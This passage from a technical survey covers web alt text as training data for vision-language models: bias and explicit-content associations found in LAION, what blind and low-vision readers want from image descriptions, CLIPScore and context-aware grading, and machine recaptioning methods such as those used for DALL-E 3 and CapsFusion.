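LAION released the dataset with a search tool that uses CLIP to find images close to a query. In September 2021, Birhane and colleagues searched for everyday words, including "aunty", "mummy", "Nigerian", "Latina" and "abuela", Spanish for grandmother. All of them returned images from pornographic sites, as did "big" and "small", and some of the results depicted rape.

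The search tool might have been at fault rather than the data, so the researchers also searched the captions directly. For every caption containing one of three words, they checked whether the caption or the image's web address also contained a term from a short list that included "porn", "sex", "hot" and "adult".

| Word in the caption | Captions | With a listed term | Of those, flagged as explicit by LAION |
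|---|---|---|---|
| Desi (South Asian) | 34,516 | 34% | 164 |
| Latina | 37,769 | 28% | 918 |
| Nun | 16,766 | 16% | 273 |

The word list is crude. It would match an adult-size nun costume and miss an explicit page that used none of the listed terms. But LAION had put the share of explicit images in the whole dataset below 1%, and the list's errors are unlikely to explain a gap this large. LAION's own CLIP-based flag caught few of the matches.

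Much of this happens because people mention a trait only when they have a reason to. Someone who posts a photograph of their grandmother has little reason to write "Latina" beside it, because the family already knows. A pornographic site uses the word as a category and repeats it beside every picture that might attract a search. Birhane and colleagues also point to earlier work on sites that fill in poor alt text to improve their search rankings.

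The ratio from the contrastive loss shows how strong the resulting association could be. If 28% of the captions containing "Latina" belong to explicit images, and explicit images make up 1% of the dataset, the word is 28 times as common in captions of explicit images as in captions overall. If LAION's flag missed many explicit images and their true share is 3%, the ratio is still about 9. An ideal contrastive model would learn this association from captions that are mostly accurate.

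A CLIP-score filter does not remove explicit pictures with explicit captions, because the two match well. The researchers also found harmless photographs whose text combined a correct description with sexual or offensive tags. Catching those requires checking the text as well as the picture, which the builders of Conceptual Captions had done but LAION's builders had not.

A word search can't show how captions describe people whose race or gender they don't mention. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) used software to locate 276.8 million people in the dataset's images and label almost 200 million of them by gender and by race or ethnicity. These labels make it possible to compare the text beside images of different groups, even when the text doesn't name the group. But the labels are software's guesses based on appearance, and the researchers release them only on request because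 they are sensitive. The study also generated 742,000 pictures to examine gender bias in Stable Diffusion, an image generator.

### Larger models and misleading cues

In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 models, with between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters, to see whether larger models are less prone to unwanted associations. They measured how much the models relied on spurious attributes, which tend to accompany the right answer without being a reason for it.

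In one test, CelebA, a model has to say whether a celebrity has blond hair. Few blond men appear in it, so a model can do well on average by treating blond hair as a female trait. The researchers therefore measured accuracy on the worst-performing group, typically blond men. In another, UrbanCars, the model has to tell city cars from country cars when both the background and a nearby object, such as a cow, may point to the wrong answer.

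| Correlation with | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models tend to differ from smaller ones in more than size, so the correlation of 0.48 for CelebA does not by itself show that size makes models fairer. When Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size, the larger one did better on ImageNet in 25 of 26 comparisons but worse on CelebA in 16. On UrbanCars, larger models scored 4.2 points lower on average, but about half of them scored higher, which suggests that size has no reliable benefit rather than that it does harm.

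Training data mattered more. Models trained on a filtered dataset of about 2 billion image-text pairs averaged 78.7% accuracy on the UrbanCars group where they did worst, compared with 54.1% for models trained on a web collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to curation, but the averages also mix different model designs, which may explain part of it. Among models of the same design, those trained on larger and better-curated datasets still tended to do better.

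Comparing models trained on different datasets doesn't isolate the effect of captions, because the pictures differ too. A model may fail on blond men because its training data includes few of them, or because caption writers mention blonde hair mainly when describing women. To separate these causes, researchers would need to train two models on the same photographs, one with the original captions and one with captions that mention hair colour equally often for everyone.

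### What a description should say about a person

Mentioning traits equally often would remove marking, but it would require a rule about which traits to mention, and people who depend on descriptions disagree on that rule.

In *It's Complicated*, Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021) interviewed 25 screen reader users who were Black, Indigenous or other people of colour, non-binary or transgender. The participants generally wanted more detail about how people in photographs look than descriptions gave them. Nineteen said this detail was particularly important when the conversation was about identity. One had argued online with an activist without knowing that the activist was a woman. The researchers recruited partly through activist groups, so the participants had probably thought about the subject more than most blind people.

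The strongest argument for naming these traits is equal access. A sighted reader can see a person's skin colour and decide whether it matters, but a blind reader can't make that choice if the description omits it. Some participants also believed that when a description leaves these traits out, listeners assume the person is white, cisgender and non-disabled.

Yet the participants left out the same details themselves. Of the 22 who regularly posted photographs, only three regularly mentioned their own race, gender and disabilities, though not always. Most assumed that their friends already knew.

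The main argument against naming race or gender is that a photograph often doesn't show it. Nineteen participants knew of times when others had described them wrongly, and 13 said it had significantly hurt them, including 9 of the 11 non-binary and transgender participants but only 4 of the 17 people of colour. One non-binary participant had tried Microsoft's Seeing AI app on photographs of themselves, and it sometimes described them as a 35-year-old woman and sometimes as a 50-year-old man.

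Almost all of them, 24 of 25, therefore preferred concrete visual details to identity labels. They wanted writers to mention skin tone, hairstyle, clothes or a white cane and let the reader draw conclusions. They disagreed about whether software should describe people's appearance. Six wanted companies to offer automatic descriptions now, nine thought companies should wait until the software improved, and ten doubted that such descriptions were appropriate at all.

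Organisations have set different limits on what alt text should say about people. Hanley and colleagues compared Facebook's automatic alt text with the guidelines of two museums, the Cooper Hewitt design museum in New York and the Museum of Contemporary Art in Chicago, as they stood in 2021.

| Trait | Facebook | Cooper Hewitt | Chicago museum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Only at very high confidence | Skin tone if visible, ethnicity if verified | Skin tone if visible, race if obvious and known |
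| Gender | Never | If clearly performed or verifiable | If evident and verifiable |
| Age | Words such as "baby" and "child" | Yes | Yes |
| Disability | No stated policy | Visible disabilities | No stated policy |

Facebook started with 200 common concepts and removed 103 of them, including words for gender and vague adjectives such as "young". It normally showed a tag only if the software's confidence score was at least about 80%, and required up to 98% for sensitive tags. One reason for this caution was that blind users can't check a tag against the picture and might embarrass themselves by relying on it.

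Hanley and colleagues argue that a confidence threshold addresses only the first of three questions: whether a label matches the one people usually give, whether it is true of the person, and whether it belongs in the description. Software may label a face as people usually do and still be wrong about the person, because race and gender are not simply visible facts. It can also recognise a wheelchair reliably, but whether to mention the wheelchair depends on what the picture is for.

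Descriptions limited to visible details can still lead readers to make assumptions about identity. A blind reader gets only the two or three cues that someone chose to write down, while a sighted person judges from many. If the description includes "person" and "red nail polish", the reader will probably infer gender from the nail polish, whether or not they should. Some of Bennett and colleagues' participants also found terms like "medium skin tone" too vague to be useful. Two thought sighted writers should share any assumptions they make about identity.

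The museums' rules depend on knowledge from outside the picture. A curator can name an artist's identity without guessing by looking up how the artist identifies, and a web author may know that a chef is Korean because she said so in an interview. But a training pair contains only the photograph and the words, so a model trained on the web author's caption learns to associate "Korean" with the chef's appearance. Training on the caption rewards the model for inferring ethnicity from a face, even though the caption is accurate and respectful.

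## What blind and low-vision readers need, and how models measure up

On a clothing website, a blind reader probably wants to know what the person in a picture is wearing, while on a news site the same reader is more likely to want to know who the person is. Most training pairs leave out the page an image came from, so a model can learn from them which texts fit an image, but not which of those texts would help someone reading a particular page.

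### What readers want on different pages

Stangl, Morris and Gurari (2020), in *Person, Shoes, Tree. Is the Person Naked?*, interviewed 28 blind or low-vision people in the United States for up to two hours each. Participants also opened several websites or apps on their own phones and talked about the images they found there. The researchers grouped the answers by the source of the image: news, social media, shopping, employment and dating sites, office documents and electronic publications.

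None of the alt text participants encountered on news sites gave them the information they needed. Some of it was only ".jpeg" or a long file name. One participant didn't know what a picture showed but was sure the article would explain it. The researchers wanted to find the range of people's preferences, so they didn't count how many participants shared each one.

What readers want from an image description depends on their goal as well as the image's source. In *Going Beyond One-Size-Fits-All Image Descriptions*, Stangl, Verma and colleagues (2021) interviewed 28 blind and low-vision people about scenarios that each combined a source with a goal, such as learning something or looking for a gift. According to the summary in *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* (Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues, 2022), readers wanted some details in every scenario, including who the people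 were, their facial expressions and the type of place, but wanted others, such as hair colour, only in some.

A model could therefore include a few things in every description without knowing anything about the page. But one of them, people's identity, is often not visible in the picture. A blind reader of the news story about the runner would want to know that she is Anna Keller, and a model can learn that only from the page.

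### Two texts for the same image

Kreiss and colleagues built Concadia from Wikipedia images that have both alt text and a caption. They removed images whose alt text was a file name, a placeholder or a note referring readers to the caption, which left 96,918 images from 41,143 articles. Each image comes with the paragraph that follows it on the page.

One photograph has the caption "Taapaca rises above Putre". Its alt text is "A town within a valley, with two snow-covered summits rising above". The caption names the volcano and the town, while the alt text says what they look like. The whole collection shows the same pattern:

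| | Descriptions | Captions |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 14.5 words | 12.8 words |
| Different words used | 63,884 | 96,908 |
| Proper nouns | Over 15% of words | Over 26% of words |
| Common word pairs | "white shirt", "dark hair" | "San Francisco", "19th century" |

Descriptions also contain more adjectives and common nouns. Superlatives are an exception, being more common in captions, perhaps because they express a judgement.

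A description tends to be closer in meaning to the caption of the same image than to a random caption, but the two share little wording. On a scale from 0 for identical texts to 1 for texts with nothing in common, their average distance was 0.78. A simple classifier told descriptions from captions correctly 79.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of its mistakes probably come from editors who write captions in the alt attribute.

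The researchers then trained models of three designs to write either descriptions or captions. Some models received only the image, while others also received text from the page. The table shows one design's CIDEr scores, which measure similarity to the human text.

| Text given to the model with the image | Writing descriptions | Writing captions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| A paragraph from beside another image | 0.19 | 0.09 |
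| The paragraph from beside this image | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| The image's other text | 0.28 | 0.19 |

Given only the image, the model was much better at writing descriptions than captions. Descriptions use a smaller vocabulary, which could make them easier to predict, so the researchers shuffled the texts among the images and retrained a model of another design. Its scores fell to 0.017 for descriptions and 0.016 for captions, almost eliminating the difference. This suggests that descriptions are easier because the image contains more of the information in them.

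Adding the paragraph beside the image raised the caption score by half and the description score by about a tenth. An unrelated paragraph didn't help, so the gain came from the original paragraph's information about the subject. Training pairs that leave out the surrounding page therefore lack information that is useful for both captions and descriptions, but more useful for captions.

The biggest improvement came from giving the model the other text that accompanies the image. On Wikipedia, where captions are far more common than alt text, a model could use the existing caption to help write a missing description. But CIDEr rewards shared wording, so part of the gain may come from copying names from the caption, which a screen reader user would hear twice.

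### Which text is better depends on the question

Kreiss and colleagues ran an experiment with 300 Concadia images to find out whether people notice the difference. They preregistered it, publishing their predictions and methods of analysis in advance. Each participant saw 32 images, each with a description or caption written by a person or by the weakest of the three models. Participants rated how much the text would help someone imagine the picture, and how much they had learned from it that they couldn't have learned from the image. Of the 421 people recruited online, 277 remained after the planned exclusions.

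Participants rated descriptions as more useful for imagining the picture and captions as more informative about things it didn't show, whether people or the model had written them. The model's descriptions were a better substitute for human descriptions than human captions were, even though participants more often rejected the model's texts as unrelated to the image.

This is good evidence that descriptions and captions serve different purposes, and that even a weak model can learn the difference if its training data separates them. But the participants could see the images, so they were guessing what would help someone who couldn't. They also saw each image without its article, so the experiment can't show which descriptions would suit the page.

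### CLIP score as a grader

Experiments like this are too slow and expensive to repeat for every new model. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, propose grading texts automatically with CLIP. From the CLIP score s(x, t), they compute the grade

CLIPScore(x, t) = 2.5 × max(s(x, t), 0)

s rarely exceeds about 0.4, so multiplying by 2.5 spreads the grades over most of the range from 0 to 1 without changing their order. Putting "A photo depicts" before each text slightly improved agreement with people. Unlike CIDEr, the method doesn't need a human-written text for comparison.

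CLIPScore was tested on about 2,800 ratings of alt text from Twitter. Sighted researchers who design and evaluate alt text systems scored each text from 0 to 3 for how useful it would probably be. CLIPScore's correlation with their ratings was 48.4, on a scale where 100 means that both put the texts in the same order and 0 means no relationship. Ranking the texts by length gave 25. The best method that compared the alt text with the words of the tweet gave only 15, probably because people don't usually describe a picture in the tweet itself.

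CLIPScore is fairly good at catching errors. In another test, the researchers compared correct MS-COCO captions with versions that replaced one thing with another, such as a motorcycle with a bicycle. CLIPScore graded the correct caption higher 87.2% of the time. How heavily a grader should penalise such errors depends partly on the reader. Sighted people often prefer a correct caption to a more specific one, but Hessel and colleagues note that MacLeod and colleagues (2017) found that opinions varied among blind and low-vision social media users.

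On captions for *New York Times* photographs, CLIPScore agreed with people's choices between two captions only 65% of the time, compared with 93% for METEOR, which compares wording with the published caption. The test favoured METEOR, since people had to choose the caption closer to the published one. But it also shows that CLIP can't judge facts that aren't visible in the picture. For a photograph of a room, CLIPScore gave a higher score to a caption that mentioned *Elle Decor*, while people preferred one that mentioned the Junior League of New York, which had organised a tour of the house.

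### What blind readers thought of the same texts

In *Context Matters*, Kreiss and colleagues tested CLIPScore on descriptions of images that appeared in Wikipedia articles. They paired each of 18 images with three articles. A photograph of a church, for example, appeared with articles on building materials, roofs and the Christian cross. Online workers, who were given no instructions about what to include, wrote 272 descriptions for people who couldn't see the images.

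Sixteen blind and low-vision people then rated 68 of the descriptions, with four people rating each one. They read the article first, then rated the description's overall quality, how well it helped them imagine the picture, and whether its details were relevant. Fifty-nine sighted people rated descriptions before and after seeing the image.

Blind participants' overall rating of a description depended about as much on its relevance to the article as on how well it let them imagine the picture (coefficients of 0.44 and 0.42 in a regression that included both). The study gives the example of a photo of a park with a gazebo in the centre and a sculpture in front. A detailed description of the gazebo's shape and roof works well in an article about gazebos, but in an article about sculpture it leaves out the sculpture, which is the reason the picture is there.

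CLIPScore gives the gazebo description the same grade in both articles, because it doesn't take the article into account. The researchers therefore also tried a version that does. Let d, i and c be CLIP's lists of numbers for the description, the image and the article text, each scaled to length 1. The new grade is

d · c + d · (i − c) / ‖i − c‖

The first part rewards a description for similarity to the article, and the second for covering what the image adds. Without the division, the two terms containing d · c would cancel and leave the ordinary CLIP score.

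| Who rated overall quality | Correlation with CLIPScore | Correlation when the grade includes the article |
|---|---|---|
| Blind and low-vision people | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Sighted people, before seeing the image | −0.01 | 0.24 |
| Sighted people, after seeing the image | 0.14 | 0.33 |

None of the correlations with the original CLIPScore was statistically significant. Adding the article improved all three, but with only 68 descriptions, a correlation must reach about 0.24 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and the one for blind readers is below that. The study is therefore better evidence that readers care about context than that this formula measures what they want.

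The weak correlations are compatible with the Twitter result because the two sets of texts were different. The Twitter texts included machine-written ones and varied widely in quality, so a grader could do well just by identifying the bad matches. In the Wikipedia study, people had written each description for the image it accompanied. CLIPScore's average grade fell from 0.73 to 0.43 when the researchers shuffled the descriptions among the images, so it could still detect a match, but its grades did not show which of the matching descriptions were useful. Filtering a dataset by CLIP score has the same limitation.

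Sighted and blind people's ratings correlated on every question, so sighted raters can provide useful evidence if they see the article and know what the text is for. The two groups differed mainly on length. Blind participants tended to rate longer descriptions higher, while sighted participants did not.

### Teaching CLIP to prefer descriptions

CLIP also fails to distinguish texts by purpose on Concadia. Zur, Kreiss and colleagues (2024), in *Updating CLIP to Prefer Descriptions Over Captions*, found that CLIP scored an image's description above its caption only 49.4% of the time, no better than chance. Its training should produce this result, because the contrastive loss favors text that appears more often with this image than with others, which is true of both "Taapaca" and "snow-covered summits".

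The researchers fine-tuned CLIP on Concadia to give each description a higher score than the corresponding caption. One version changed all the model's parameters, and another used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. They also tried a more complicated training objective that confines the distinction between descriptions and captions to one part of the model's internal representation.

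The researchers tested CLIP on image classification to see whether it had lost other abilities. One test used CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 categories. The scores below are F1 scores, which reflect both missed and wrongly labelled images.

| Fine-tuning | CIFAR-100 | Correlation with blind readers' overall ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | 0.08 |
| Simple objective, all parameters | 30.9% | 0.24 |
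| Simple objective, LoRA | 55.6% | 0.29 |
| Confined objective, all parameters | 42.8% | 0.29 |
| Confined objective, LoRA | 53.7% | 0.20 |

With LoRA and the simple objective, CLIP gave the description the higher score about 90% of the time, but it became worse at recognising objects. It lost 6 points on CIFAR-100 and about 10 points each on ImageNet and Food101, a collection of food photographs. Changing all the parameters did much more damage.

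The ratings in the last column are for the same 68 Wikipedia descriptions. A correlation of 0.29 is an improvement, but it accounts for only about 8% of the variation in blind readers' ratings. Description length accounted for about 15%, so counting characters would have predicted the ratings better. Fine-tuning did little to help CLIP recognise irrelevant details, which is unsurprising because the researchers left out Concadia's article text.

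Names are a further problem. The researchers examined how individual words affected the scores for a photograph of Jimi Hendrix playing a guitar. His name raised the score for how well the text matched the image, but lowered the score from the part of the model that separated descriptions from captions. Names are less common in Concadia's descriptions than in its captions, so the model could reasonably learn this from the data. Yet blind readers want to know who is in a picture. Every image in Concadia has a caption, and if the caption gives the name, an editor can leave it out of the alt text without depriving anyone. A model that learns to do the same will also leave names out on pages where no caption gives them.

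### When longer descriptions are better

Blind readers' preference for longer descriptions conflicts with accessibility guidance, which often recommends keeping alt text short. It could also mislead developers who use automatic graders. Kreiss and colleagues tested SPURTS, which grades a description without using the image. Its grades correlated with blind readers' overall ratings, but mostly because both tended to be higher for longer texts. Once the analysis accounted for length, the grades added almost no information about the ratings. A developer who optimised a model for such a grade could end up with longer descriptions that were no more useful or accurate.

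Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026), in *When More Words Say Less*, separated length from content. They took 5,000 images from MS-COCO, which has five human captions for each image, and used GPT-4o mini to write two new texts per image. The composite text combined the details from all five captions, while the verbose text restated one caption in more words. For example, one caption describes three girls playing a video game together. The composite adds that they are young, sitting next to each other and using a Nintendo Wii. The verbose version refers to "a total of three girls who are engaged in the activity".

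Thirty online participants saw images with pairs of descriptions and chose the one they would want if they couldn't see the picture. They preferred composite texts to verbose ones of similar length, and to the original captions even after the analysis allowed for length. These choices show that they valued the extra details rather than the extra words. However, the instructions warned them that a long text might contain less information than a short one, so the study doesn't show what people would choose without that reminder.

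The researchers also measured how specific each text was. They used CLIPScore to rank all 5,000 images by how well each matched the text, then recorded the correct image's rank. A rank of 1 means that the text matched its own image better than any other.

| Text | Average rank of the correct image |
|---|---|
| Description written by GPT-4o mini from the image | 7.9 |
| Composite of five human captions | 12.2 |
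| One human caption | 26.8 |
| Verbose version of that caption | 34.2 |

Longer captions tended to be more specific when people wrote them, but not when models did. Someone who writes more usually has more to say, whereas a model can just add padding. The added specificity may help explain the blind readers' preference in the Wikipedia study, where people had written all the descriptions. If so, developers can't assume that making a model's captions longer will bring the same benefit.

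The wording of a request for short descriptions also affects how specific they are. When the researchers asked GPT-4o mini to be as concise as possible, its descriptions became shorter and slightly more specific. Descriptions written under a 200-character limit were less specific than the concise ones, even at the same length. The researchers suggest that a general request lets the model select which details to keep, while a strict limit may make it drop details arbitrarily.

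A specific description can still be unhelpful. Kapur and colleagues point out that mentioning a red roof in the background might identify a picture better than mentioning a person in the foreground, even if the reader only cares about the person. The gazebo description is just as specific in the article on sculpture, where it is unhelpful. Contrastive training and this measure of specificity both reward text that picks out one image from many, so a developer can't use either to determine which details a page needs.

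CLIP's design also limits how well it can grade or learn from long descriptions. It processes at most 77 tokens, and any text beyond that doesn't affect the score. Kapur and colleagues had to exclude longer texts from their measurements, and Kreiss and colleagues warn that the same limit cuts off much of an article when CLIP is given it as context.

### Writing alt text with a model

A generative model can receive the page along with the image, even if its original training pairs had no page. Raees, Iwamoto and colleagues (2026), in *How University Disability Services Professionals Write Image Descriptions for HCI Figures*, studied how twelve staff members at university disability offices wrote alt text for figures in research papers on human-computer interaction, a field most of them knew little about. They described four figures from one paper without AI, then four from another with ChatGPT-4o.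 Most uploaded the whole paper before asking about individual figures.

With ChatGPT, everyone finished within 20 minutes. Without it, they all used the full 50 minutes, and two didn't finish. The AI-assisted texts averaged 141 words, compared with 104 for the others. The researchers then chose one text of each kind for 12 of the figures, and 11 experts in the field rated them out of 5 without being told how they had been written.

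| Quality | Staff alone | Staff with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3.73 | 4.27 |
| Completeness | 3.80 | 4.41 |
| Clarity | 3.60 | 4.24 |
| Effectiveness | 3.17 | 4.15 |
| Descriptiveness | 3.16 | 4.15 |

All five differences were statistically significant. Better organisation seems to have helped as well as length, since the experts praised the structure of the AI-assisted texts and criticised some of the others for repeating the figure's caption. They also complained that some texts were too long. The staff were describing unfamiliar research under time pressure, so the comparison doesn't show that ChatGPT would improve on alt text that researchers write for their own papers. The staff also all worked without AI first, so they may have improved with practice.

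The staff did little to check the output. About 65% of their requests simply asked ChatGPT to write alt text, and fewer than 10% asked it to improve its text. In one diagram of classroom layouts, yellow dots marked the positions of small devices. The alt text placed the dots at the centre of each group of tables, but an expert noticed that some were at the ends. A blind student could not easily discover this mistake, and longer descriptions leave more room for such errors.

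Both 2026 studies used OpenAI models that newer ones have since overtaken, and the newer models may make fewer mistakes about where the dots are. Neither study had blind readers rate the texts. The experts who rated them could see each figure but didn't have the full paper, so their ratings don't show whether a blind student could follow the paper's argument from the alt text.

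## Replacing web text with machine-written and dense human captions

A model that can draft alt text can also write training captions for other models. Developers now use such models to recaption hundreds of millions of images at a time, adding information that web authors leave out. To do this, a developer chooses a captioner (a generative model that describes images), gives it an instruction, runs it on every image in a dataset, and then either replaces the web text with the new captions or trains on a mixture of the two.

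For the photograph of the runner, a captioner might write "A woman in a red jacket runs along a wet path beside a river, with trees on the far bank." This describes the picture more fully than the shop's title or the string of keywords would. But from the picture alone, the captioner can't identify the runner as Anna Keller or the day as Tuesday, and will mention Basel only if it recognises the bridge. Recaptioning replaces whatever was in the alt attribute with a description, and how much the loss of names and titles matters depends on what the model is for.

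### DALL-E 3

The method became popular with DALL-E 3, an image generator that OpenAI released in 2023. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, Betker, Goh and colleagues list four things that web text commonly omits: ordinary objects such as the sink in a kitchen, the position and number of objects, their colours and sizes, and any words in the picture. They add that some alt text is wrong for its image because it is an advertisement or a meme.

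They first trained a captioner on the same kind of image-text pairs, and it learned to leave out details, as the web authors tended to. They then fine-tuned one copy of it to write short captions, using a small set of captions that described only the main subject, and fine-tuned another copy on long, detailed captions.

One picture of a bathroom had the alt text "now at victorian plumbing.co.uk". The short caption describes a white modern bathtub on a wooden floor. The long one adds three pendant lights, a large window, a potted plant and "a serene and relaxing ambiance". For another picture, the short caption mentions a jar of rhubarb liqueur, while the long one describes pieces of rhubarb waiting to be pickled. They can't both be right, and each includes a guess about something the photograph probably doesn't show.

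To compare the captions, the researchers trained three image generators on the same pictures. One used only the original web text, one used 95% short machine captions, and one used 95% long machine captions. The researchers generated 50,000 images with each model and graded them by CLIP score. Both models trained on machine captions scored slightly higher than the one trained on web text when the prompts were original web captions, and much higher when the prompts were long machine captions.

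Betker and colleagues conclude that machine captions have no downside for training image generators. Their test could easily have missed one, because the captioner received each picture as a CLIP embedding and a CLIP model graded the results, so details that CLIP doesn't represent would have affected neither the captions nor the scores. They also didn't test whether the generators could still depict particular people, places or products.

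The researchers next tried mixtures with 65%, 80%, 90% and 95% long machine-written captions. The 65% mixture did so badly that they stopped testing it partway through. Among the other three, each increase in the share of machine captions raised the score. The researchers trained DALL-E 3 on 95% machine captions and 5% original text.

OpenAI kept some original text because an image generator learns accidental patterns in its training captions. If every caption starts with "a" or ends with a full stop, the generator may do worse on prompts that don't. Text written by people varies naturally in these ways. Even so, DALL-E 3 worked best with prompts that matched the length of its training captions, so OpenAI used GPT-4 to expand users' short requests before passing them to the generator.

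### Recovering images for CLIP

A CLIP-score filter discards a good photograph if its alt text is bad. *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning* (Nguyen, Gadre and colleagues, 2023) used machine captions to recover such photographs from DataComp's pools. The researchers kept the original text for the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP scores. For the rest, they generated new captions with the BLIP2 model and kept those that met the same score cutoff.

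In a pool of 128 million pairs, this mixture beat the best filter for original text by 2 percentage points on ImageNet and by 4 points on average across 38 tasks. The effect on retrieval was much larger:

| Training text | Average retrieval score |
|---|---|
| All original text | 13.2% |
| Original text, top 30% | 19.7% |
| Original text for the top 30%, filtered BLIP2 captions for the rest | 38.0% |
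| BLIP2 captions for every image | 41.7% |

Part of this gain may come from similarity between the training captions and the test. Half of the retrieval score comes from MS-COCO, and BLIP2 had trained on MS-COCO captions. But retrieval also improved on Flickr30K, and it rose by more than half on both datasets when the researchers replaced only the text, so better captions helped even without the recovered photographs.

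The best mixture's ImageNet lead over the best filter for original text shrank from 2.5 points in a pool of 400 million pairs to 1.2 points in a pool of 1.28 billion. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this is because machine captions have limited variety. Each BLIP2 caption tended to be longer than the web text and to contain more words for visible things, but the BLIP2 captions as a whole had fewer distinct three-word sequences. A captioner describes similar pictures in more similar words than web authors do.

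Choosing a captioner is hard because a higher CIDEr score does not always mean better training captions. The usual practice is to fine-tune captioners on MS-COCO and pick the one with the highest score. Fine-tuning raised BLIP2's CIDEr score on one benchmark from 80.6 to 119.7, but made its captions worse for teaching CLIP to recognise objects.

| Captioner | Distinct three-word sequences in a million captions | ImageNet accuracy of the resulting CLIP | Flickr30K retrieval |
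|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP2 | 2.7 million | 28.1% | 50.7% |
| BLIP2, fine-tuned on MS-COCO | 2.0 million | 22.7% | 54.9% |
| CoCa | 4.5 million | 32.1% | 39.5% |
| CoCa, fine-tuned on MS-COCO | 1.8 million | 25.2% | 54.2% |

MS-COCO's annotators described ordinary objects in plain terms, and both captioners learned to do the same. Their captions became more useful for finding a photograph from a plain description but less useful for learning ImageNet's 1,000 categories, many of which are breeds and species.

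### When a kingbird becomes a small bird

Li, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?*, applied the method to all of DataComp-1B. They used a version of LLaVA-1.5 built on the language model LLaMA-3 and prompted it for captions that were "as descriptive as possible". The average caption length rose from about 10 words to 49. They used OpenAI's GPT-4V to rate the captions for fluency and fit to the image, and the new ones scored 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.71 for the originals.

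One photograph had the alt text "Western Kingbird". The new caption describes a small, grey and yellow bird with a black beak, perched on a brown branch. It gives far more visual detail, but a model trained on it would not learn the bird's name.

The researchers trained CLIP models on different mixtures, choosing at random between the two captions each time an image came up:

| Share of original text | ImageNet accuracy | Finding the MS-COCO image for a text | Finding the text for an MS-COCO image |
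|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36.0% | 34.1% | 53.0% |
| 10% | 58.4% | 40.5% | 60.9% |
| 50% | 67.2% | 42.7% | 61.9% |
| 80% | 69.2% | 42.2% | 61.5% |
| 100% | 69.7% | 37.7% | 57.3% |
| Both captions joined together | 43.3% | 35.6% | 57.8% |

Training only on machine captions nearly halved ImageNet accuracy, but every mixture of machine captions and original web text did better at retrieval than either alone. Li and colleagues used 80% original text for most of their later experiments. That mixture lowered ImageNet accuracy by half a point and improved average retrieval by 3.4 points.

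The last row suggests that lost names explain only part of the fall on ImageNet, where the model has to match a picture with the name of its category. Joining the two captions kept every name, yet accuracy was only 43.3%. A model trained only on long texts probably handles a short one like "a photo of a kingbird" badly, even if its training data included the word. Adding 10% original text supplied both names and short texts, and accuracy rose by 22 points.

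The long captions did teach CLIP more about attributes. Training on the mixture raised its score from 57.1% to 66.4% on a test of which attribute belongs to which object. On a set of 1,000 city photographs with long captions, the model found the right image for 87.3% of the captions, up from 50.9%. GPT-4V wrote those captions, so the second test favours a model trained on machine-written text.

### Fusing the two texts

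A mixture affects generative models differently. In *CapsFusion*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained captioning models on the same LAION images paired with different texts. The machine captions came from BLIP, BLIP2's predecessor. The table shows CIDEr scores on MS-COCO for three amounts of training data.

| Training text | 10 million pairs | 50 million pairs | 100 million pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
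| Original text | 75.1 | 81.0 | 85.5 |
| Machine captions | 102.5 | 100.9 | 96.9 |
| Half of each | 90.5 | 93.3 | 95.0 |
| Fused captions | 107.7 | 112.4 | 115.7 |

Models trained on machine captions started well ahead of those trained on web text, but got worse with more data while the web-text models kept improving. The BLIP captions were repetitive and only about nine words long. In a sample of 10 million, they contained 10 million distinct three-word sequences, against about 55 million in the web text. On SEED-Bench, a broader multiple-choice test, models trained on web text scored higher, 48.7% to 43.2%. Their lead was largest on questions about printed words, 34.1% to 12.9%, as one would expect if captions that copy words from the image teach a model to read.

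The mixture scored between the two pure sets at every size because of the generative loss. An ideal generative model writes each kind of text as often as it occurs in training, so a model trained on half of each will sometimes write a description and sometimes an alt text. A contrastive model only scores texts, so it does not have to produce either style, and it can learn a bird's name from one caption and its colours from another. Yu and colleagues point out that earlier work on CLIP, including VeCLIP by Lai and colleagues, had found the original text indispensable in such mixtures.

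The models trained on BLIP captions also lost world knowledge. In Yu and colleagues' examples, they no longer named celebrities, famous artworks or the places where events happened. The researchers trace this to BLIP's training data, which included Conceptual Captions. The makers of that dataset had replaced names with words like "person" and "city" in 2018 to help a captioning model.

To fix this, they merged the two texts. They gave ChatGPT the web text and the BLIP caption for a million images and asked it to combine them into a well-formed sentence that kept the real-world details. They then trained a smaller language model to do the same and ran it on 128 million pairs, which took 128 processors about 12 days. For one image, the web text listed the year, make and dimensions of a horse trailer in a string of abbreviations, and BLIP's caption described a large horse trailer parked in a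 parking lot. ChatGPT's version gave the make and dimensions in a readable sentence about a trailer in a parking lot.

Fused captions gave the best scores in the table, reaching 49.8% on SEED-Bench, but they scored only 20.0% for reading printed words, still well below the original text. The language model that merges the texts has no access to the image, so it cannot check either text against it. In an example about the game Minecraft, BLIP had written that a man was holding a "creeper", and the fused caption repeats this. Fused captions also keep dates and places that aren't visible in the image, which leads generative models to invent such details.

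Rewriting the web text without a machine caption worked even worse. A language model asked only to rephrase the text made up scenes to fill the gaps. At the smallest size, the model trained on these rewrites scored 71.6, lower than the one trained on the original text.

*Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training* (2025) trains a captioner on pairs of better and worse captions so that it learns to avoid unsupported statements, and separately teaches it to include more knowledge. The paper reports that 100 million of these captions were significantly better than the original alt text for training vision-language models.

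### What the captioner adds

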